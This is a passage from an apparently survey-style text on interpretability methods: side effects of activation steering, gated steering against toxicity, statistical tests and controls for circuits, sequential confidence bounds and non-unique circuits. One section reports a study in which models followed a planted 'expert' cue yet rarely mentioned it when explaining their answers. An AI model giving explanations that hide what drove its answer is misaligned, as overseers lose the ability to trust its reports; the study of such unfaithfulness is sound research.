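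Strong side effects occurred mainly when two planes overlapped and the source was closely aligned with the decision. The correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a qualitatively different trend.

This account can explain why A affects B more strongly than B affects A. It can't explain effects with opposite signs, because neither overlap nor the angle has a sign. It also gives the source a larger role than the 67-behaviour matrices do, where the target's identity alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size and the source's only 5% to 15%. Both results can hold because the experiments differ. One removes a plane while the other adds a direction, and targets that share one decision may differ less in sensitivity than 67 varied behaviours.

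### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional steering is meant to reduce side effects by not steering the model on most inputs. CAST, an early method of this kind, compares the model's state with a condition direction and steers only if they are similar enough. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a variant of angular steering that rotates the state instead of adding a vector, and does so only when the state already points partly towards the target feature.

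Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a gradual gate instead of a switch. At each token and layer, a classifier estimates the probability g that the state belongs to unwanted text. The new state is

h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

where T is any steering method. If T adds a vector αv, this simplifies to h + gαv, so a token with g = 0.05 receives a twentieth of the usual push. In the toxicity experiments, they trained the classifier on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones.

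They compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. MERA adjusts the steering strength according to a state's distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to have little effect on harmless inputs.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
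|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.39% | 10.66 | 74.19% |
| Difference of means on every token | 14.19% | 11.12 | 73.05% |
| Difference of means with the gate | 9.79% | 11.02 | 73.02% |
| CAST | 11.13% | 11.12 | 74.27% |
| MERA | 15.28% | 11.00 | 72.06% |
| AlphaSteer | 16.32% | 11.08 | 72.72% |

The gate removed another 4.4 points of toxicity with about the same loss of MMLU accuracy. CAST reduced toxicity almost as much and kept the MMLU score at its original level, so the better choice here depends on how much a developer values the point of accuracy that the gated method loses. The gated method has a clearer advantage on Gemma 2 2B, where it lowered toxicity from 18.53% to 3.48% and lost 1.3 points on MMLU, while CAST lowered toxicity only to 14.07%.

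The gate needs a set of neutral examples and a feature that a linear classifier can detect. If the classifier is poor, the method loses most of its benefit over ordinary steering. Perplexity and MMLU measure only general abilities, so these results don't show whether the gate preserves related properties.

Siu and colleagues tested a wider range of side effects and added a condition based on CAST to their five steering methods. Compared with unconditional steering, this usually reduced entanglement while remaining effective. It worked badly for bias, and they suggest this was because questions about bias resembled the neutral prompts used to set the threshold, so steering switched on too often. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against hallucination still made the model more explicitly biased and worsened its moral judgements.

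A gate limits which inputs receive the steering vector, but those inputs still get all of the vector's effects on other behaviours. Some methods therefore also restrict which parts of the state they change. SADI, another method that *Don't Lose Focus* describes, alters only the elements with the largest activation differences. *GAPS* (2026) goes further, with a separate decision for each neuron at every generation step about whether to steer it.

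## Controls and statistical tests for a specific claim, 2024 to 2026

Researchers choose which neurons to steer, or which heads belong in a circuit, by measuring effects. The size of an effect is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of a different choice. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into formal tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier papers.

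### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower. The probability may differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score on it.
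- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge.

To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in the score, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the data show that fewer than 90% of these random removals changed the score less than removing that edge did.

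| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from short programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Range of years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit can also pass when there are too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

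The published circuits did much better on two less strict tests, which compare them with random circuits. The circuits for indirect objects and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But when removal meant substituting values from similar prompts, removing either of these circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for the heads of the indirect object circuit. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself.

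### What each control rules out

A random circuit of the same size is one kind of matched control. Others rule out different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of random components | Removing any components would do this much damage | The chosen ones are in an unusually sensitive layer |
| Random components from the same layers | The layer accounts for the effect | The components serve every task |
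| Random directions that change the state equally | Any push of this size would change the output | The fitting procedure finds an effective direction whatever the labels |
| An unrelated task | The intervention damages the model in general | A closely related feature is responsible |
| Held-out inputs | The components looked important by luck | The effect depends on the type of prompt |

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a random control group for interventions on groups of learned features. The control group has the same number of features as the group being tested, spread across the layers in the same way and chosen from the same eligible set, so the two groups differ only in their connection to the concept.

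Held-out inputs matter because selecting the largest effects exaggerates them. If a researcher measures 144 heads and keeps the five with the largest effects, some will be included by chance, and measuring them again on the same prompts would repeat the error. The number of comparisons also matters because, at the usual 5% threshold, about seven of 144 heads with no effect would pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The salmon's brain seemed to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights: some activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, but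 other spurious findings are large enough to remain after correction. The paper therefore recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomised network as a control. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained copy, can show more precisely where a result comes from.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied most of these controls to one case. In the target task, copying, GPT-2 small read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 sequences, selected the five whose removal impaired copying most, and measured their effects on 100 new sequences. The unrelated task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

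The measure was the drop in the log probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Accuracy would have missed much of the effect of removing a head. The model copied 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing an answer. It got none of the sums right, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

The table gives the average effect of removing one head at a time. Each range covers the middle 90% of values from 1,000 random sets of five heads.

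| Heads | Copying | Copying minus arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.139 |
| Random heads, mean | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Random heads, range | −0.033 to 0.113 | −0.130 to 0.163 |
| Random heads from the same layers, mean | 0.051 | – |
| Random heads from the same layers, range | 0.001 to 0.098 | – |

A drop of 0.412 nats means the probability of the right word falls by about a third, compared with about 3% for random heads. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads, whether or not they came from the same layers. The same-layer comparison is important because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage could affect all later layers. Since the effect also held up on new sequences, there is good evidence that these heads matter for copying.

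The last column does not show that they are specialised for copying. The effect on copying is 0.412 and the difference between tasks is 0.139, so the effect on arithmetic must be 0.273, about two thirds as large. Random sets also affect the two tasks unequally. About 77 of the 1,000 had an advantage on copying of at least 0.139 (p = 0.078), so a difference of this size can arise without specialisation. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the advantage shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

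This does not show that the heads are general-purpose either. The control task is weak because GPT-2 small can't add, so removing a head may change how readily the model produces certain numbers without disturbing any arithmetic. A task the model can do would be more informative. The same procedure did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where the selected heads had an advantage of 0.492 and no random set of heads matched it.

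Huang also found an error in the ablation code. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero after a matrix had mixed the heads together, so it removed a bit of every head. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct method (r = 0.06), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Comparing the selected heads with random ones might not have revealed the error, since the faulty code would have treated both groups the same way. Huang's corrected code automatically checks that an ablation sets only the chosen head's values to zero and that the original output returns afterwards.

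### A standard fixed before the data

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested the harder claim that a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the prompt said an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of their explanations. A model could still use the cue while composing an explanation without mentioning it, so the text alone can't show whether the explanation drew on the cue.

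To avoid searching for favourable results, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one group for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the controls and pass marks before the final test. The main intervention was made at the layer whose activations best revealed the cue, even if an intervention worked better at another layer.

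This separation mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the cue's direction had a small but statistically clear effect on the second group of questions (0.0018), but on the final group the estimate was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

Three kinds of evidence initially looked favourable:

| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
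| A few components carry the effect | They have 2.42 times the effect of random ones | Other questions, with a required ratio of 2 | The ratio is 1.85 |
| Activations from the answering run influence the explaining run | Patching them in shifts the output by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue | The shift is 0.189 |
| A direction reveals the cue | It explains 94% to 97% of the relevant variance | Directions fitted to scrambled cue labels | They reproduce most of the largest effect |

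The second control shows that nearly any activations of this kind would have shifted the output, whichever option the expert had named. The third needs more explanation. Eftekharizadeh scaled effects so that 1 is the change produced by naming a different option in the prompt. The main requirement concerned the ratio

R = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

The upper end of its 95% interval had to be below 0.5. The cue direction's own effect also had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to lie within 0.10 of zero. The last condition excluded no controls because the effects were so small.

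In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, reliably larger than the effect of random directions that matched the normal variation of the activations. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it seems to come from the fitting procedure rather than the cue. Testing only random directions would not have revealed this. The scrambled control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which options the fit compares. In the other two main models, the effect was either undetectable or about 0.01% of the natural change.

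Llama-3.2-1B passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value instead of removing it. But the effect was only 0.00047, and the edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's. Edits can differ in size even when the directions are scaled to the same length. For example, if the state is (3, 1), removing its component along (1, 0) moves it by 3, while removing its component along (0, 1) moves it by 1, although both directions have length 1. Researchers therefore have to measure how far each intervention moves the state.

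### Why failure does not prove absence

The failed tests don't show that the cue has no effect on explanations, because each test covers only one intervention, at one place, with one measure of the output. In two of the main models, the chosen layer was very early (layers 2 and 3), perhaps because the cue's wording is easiest to recover there. The explanation might depend on a later version of the same information. The cue could also act through a nonlinear code or through components outside the tested set. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that an influence on the explanation is "not established".

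The models always explained the same answer, so changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and a clean pass would have had the same limit.

A null result is more informative when its interval is narrow and the claim is specific. Suppose someone claims that a particular direction accounts for at least 10% of an effect. An interval from −1% to 1% would refute that claim, but an interval from −20% to 20% would not. Neither interval would refute the broader claim that the model uses the information somewhere.

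### Checking results as they arrive

A researcher can narrow a confidence interval by running more prompts, but may be tempted to check the result after every hundred and stop when it is favourable. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check adds another opportunity for error, so the overall chance of at least one miss rises above 5%.

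Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, avoids this problem with a confidence sequence, which provides a range for the true average after every prompt. If θ is the true average and Cₙ is the range after n prompts, the guarantee is

P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that none of the ranges is ever wrong. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

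The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

half-width = √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The δₙ add up to δ, however long the experiment runs. After 2,000 prompts the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an ordinary interval from the same type of formula, so allowing the experiment to stop early makes the interval more than twice as wide.

A second version, based on betting, adapts to how much the scores vary. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the true average is m. After n scores Y, the capital is

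Kₙ(m) = Π(1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m))

where the gambler has to choose each stake λₜ before seeing the score. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the researcher can rule out every m against which the capital has reached 20. On the indirect-object task, this reduced the half-width after 2,000 prompts to about 0.005.

The guarantee requires that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the researcher specify in advance which inputs and interventions the average covers, and that the inputs be drawn independently from that population. Researchers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, but they have to choose each one before seeing its score and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If they examine K circuits and report the best, they also need a correction, such as replacing δ with δ/K for each circuit.

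The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistics. Asiaee tested a simplified network for recognising handwritten digits by swapping some of its internal values with those from another image. The simplified network agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

In GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads of the indirect object circuit recovered an average of 97% of the lost logit difference. The betting method needed 102 prompts to certify a recovery of at least 90%, and 110 prompts when only three heads were restored. The three-head result is a reliable estimate of recovery, but it can't show that those heads are the whole mechanism, because their restored values already contain the results of earlier processing. Asiaee also counted any recovery above 100% as 100% to keep scores within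 the required range. This hides prompts where a patch overshoots.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score may not identify a single mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network small enough to search exhaustively, which has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR (1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and each allowed an average of about 536 ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons. A search that started from two candidate algorithms instead found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

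Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that isn't needed, because the count wasn't limited to minimal circuits. Two inputs also give few ways to tell mechanisms apart. Networks that learned several logical functions at once allowed fewer explanations, but wider networks allowed many more. In part of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the search found 3,209 valid circuits.

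*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that differences between circuits can be superficial. In its main task, models copied a rare or common word from earlier in a sequence. ACDC searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixed sample. Three searches for each combination of model and sample produced 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits shared between 37% and 79% of their combined edges on average, depending on the model. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches that used words from the same frequency range.

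These structural differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Edges found for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The edges common to all five conditions were less accurate than the full circuits, but using every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap in all but the smallest model. Internal states were also interchangeable between ranges. In the four larger models, copying the last-token state from a prompt in one range into a prompt from another, at the most effective layer, made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same range.

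A test that could not detect different mechanisms would give the same result, so the paper includes a positive control. The control uses small transformers trained to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, at least in small models built to have one.

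The two papers are compatible. Word frequency doesn't change the rule for copying, so it is reasonable that one mechanism would serve every frequency range, but this result doesn't show whether the competing explanations of the XOR network are also superficial. Together, the papers suggest that researchers should repeat a search before attaching importance to a particular edge, and should test whether a circuit found under one condition works under another before claiming that the mechanisms differ.

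Several circuits may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model's output, but a claim that the network computes its answer in one particular way requires evidence against the alternatives.

### A test plan for one claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should also state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components cover all relevant routes, patching does not activate a dormant route, and the measure reflects the property in the claim. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more, but the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal such a section.

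An invented example is the claim that a language model encodes whether a subject is singular or plural in a single direction d of the residual stream, at the subject noun after layer 10, and uses that direction to choose between "is" and "are". The measure is logit(are) − logit(is) after texts such as "The key near the doors".

Before the final test, the researcher writes down the prompts, thresholds and assumptions, and reserves nouns and sentence patterns that played no part in finding d. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, which checks the code. The tests then follow in order:

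1. Change "key" to "keys" in the reserved prompts. If the model's preference doesn't shift towards "are", it doesn't have the behaviour that the claim is meant to explain.
2. Patch d from the plural prompt into the singular one, and also in the opposite direction in case later components compensate. Continue until the confidence sequence is narrow. If both effects are close to zero, the model does not use d as claimed. A wide interval that includes zero calls for more prompts.
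3. Patch the whole state at the same position as a reference. If d has an effect but the whole state does not, the claim that the network normally uses d there fails.
4. Patch 1,000 random directions, scaled to move the state as far as d does. If more than 5% of them have an effect at least as large, there is nothing unusual about d.
5. Fit new directions after shuffling the labels "singular" and "plural", and match the size of their edits too. If they reproduce half of the effect or more, the claim fails the standard set in advance, because too much of the effect comes from the fitting procedure.
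6. Use nouns whose spelling doesn't reveal their number, such as "children" and "bus". If patching d makes the model treat "bus" as plural and "children" as singular, d carries the final "s" and not grammatical number.
7. Test other behaviours. Patching d should also change "has" to "have", but it should leave the tense of the verb and the meaning of the noun alone. If tense changes as much as number does, d is not specific. A cross-effect matrix can extend this test to many more behaviours.
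8. Repeat the patch while keeping later neurons within their ordinary ranges, as a divergence check. If the effect disappears, it depended on activity that ordinary prompts don't produce, and the claim about normal processing fails.
9. Search again with different prompts and starting points. If a direction nearly at right angles to d passes the same tests, number is not confined to a single direction. The researcher would then have to withdraw that part of the claim, even if the model does use d.
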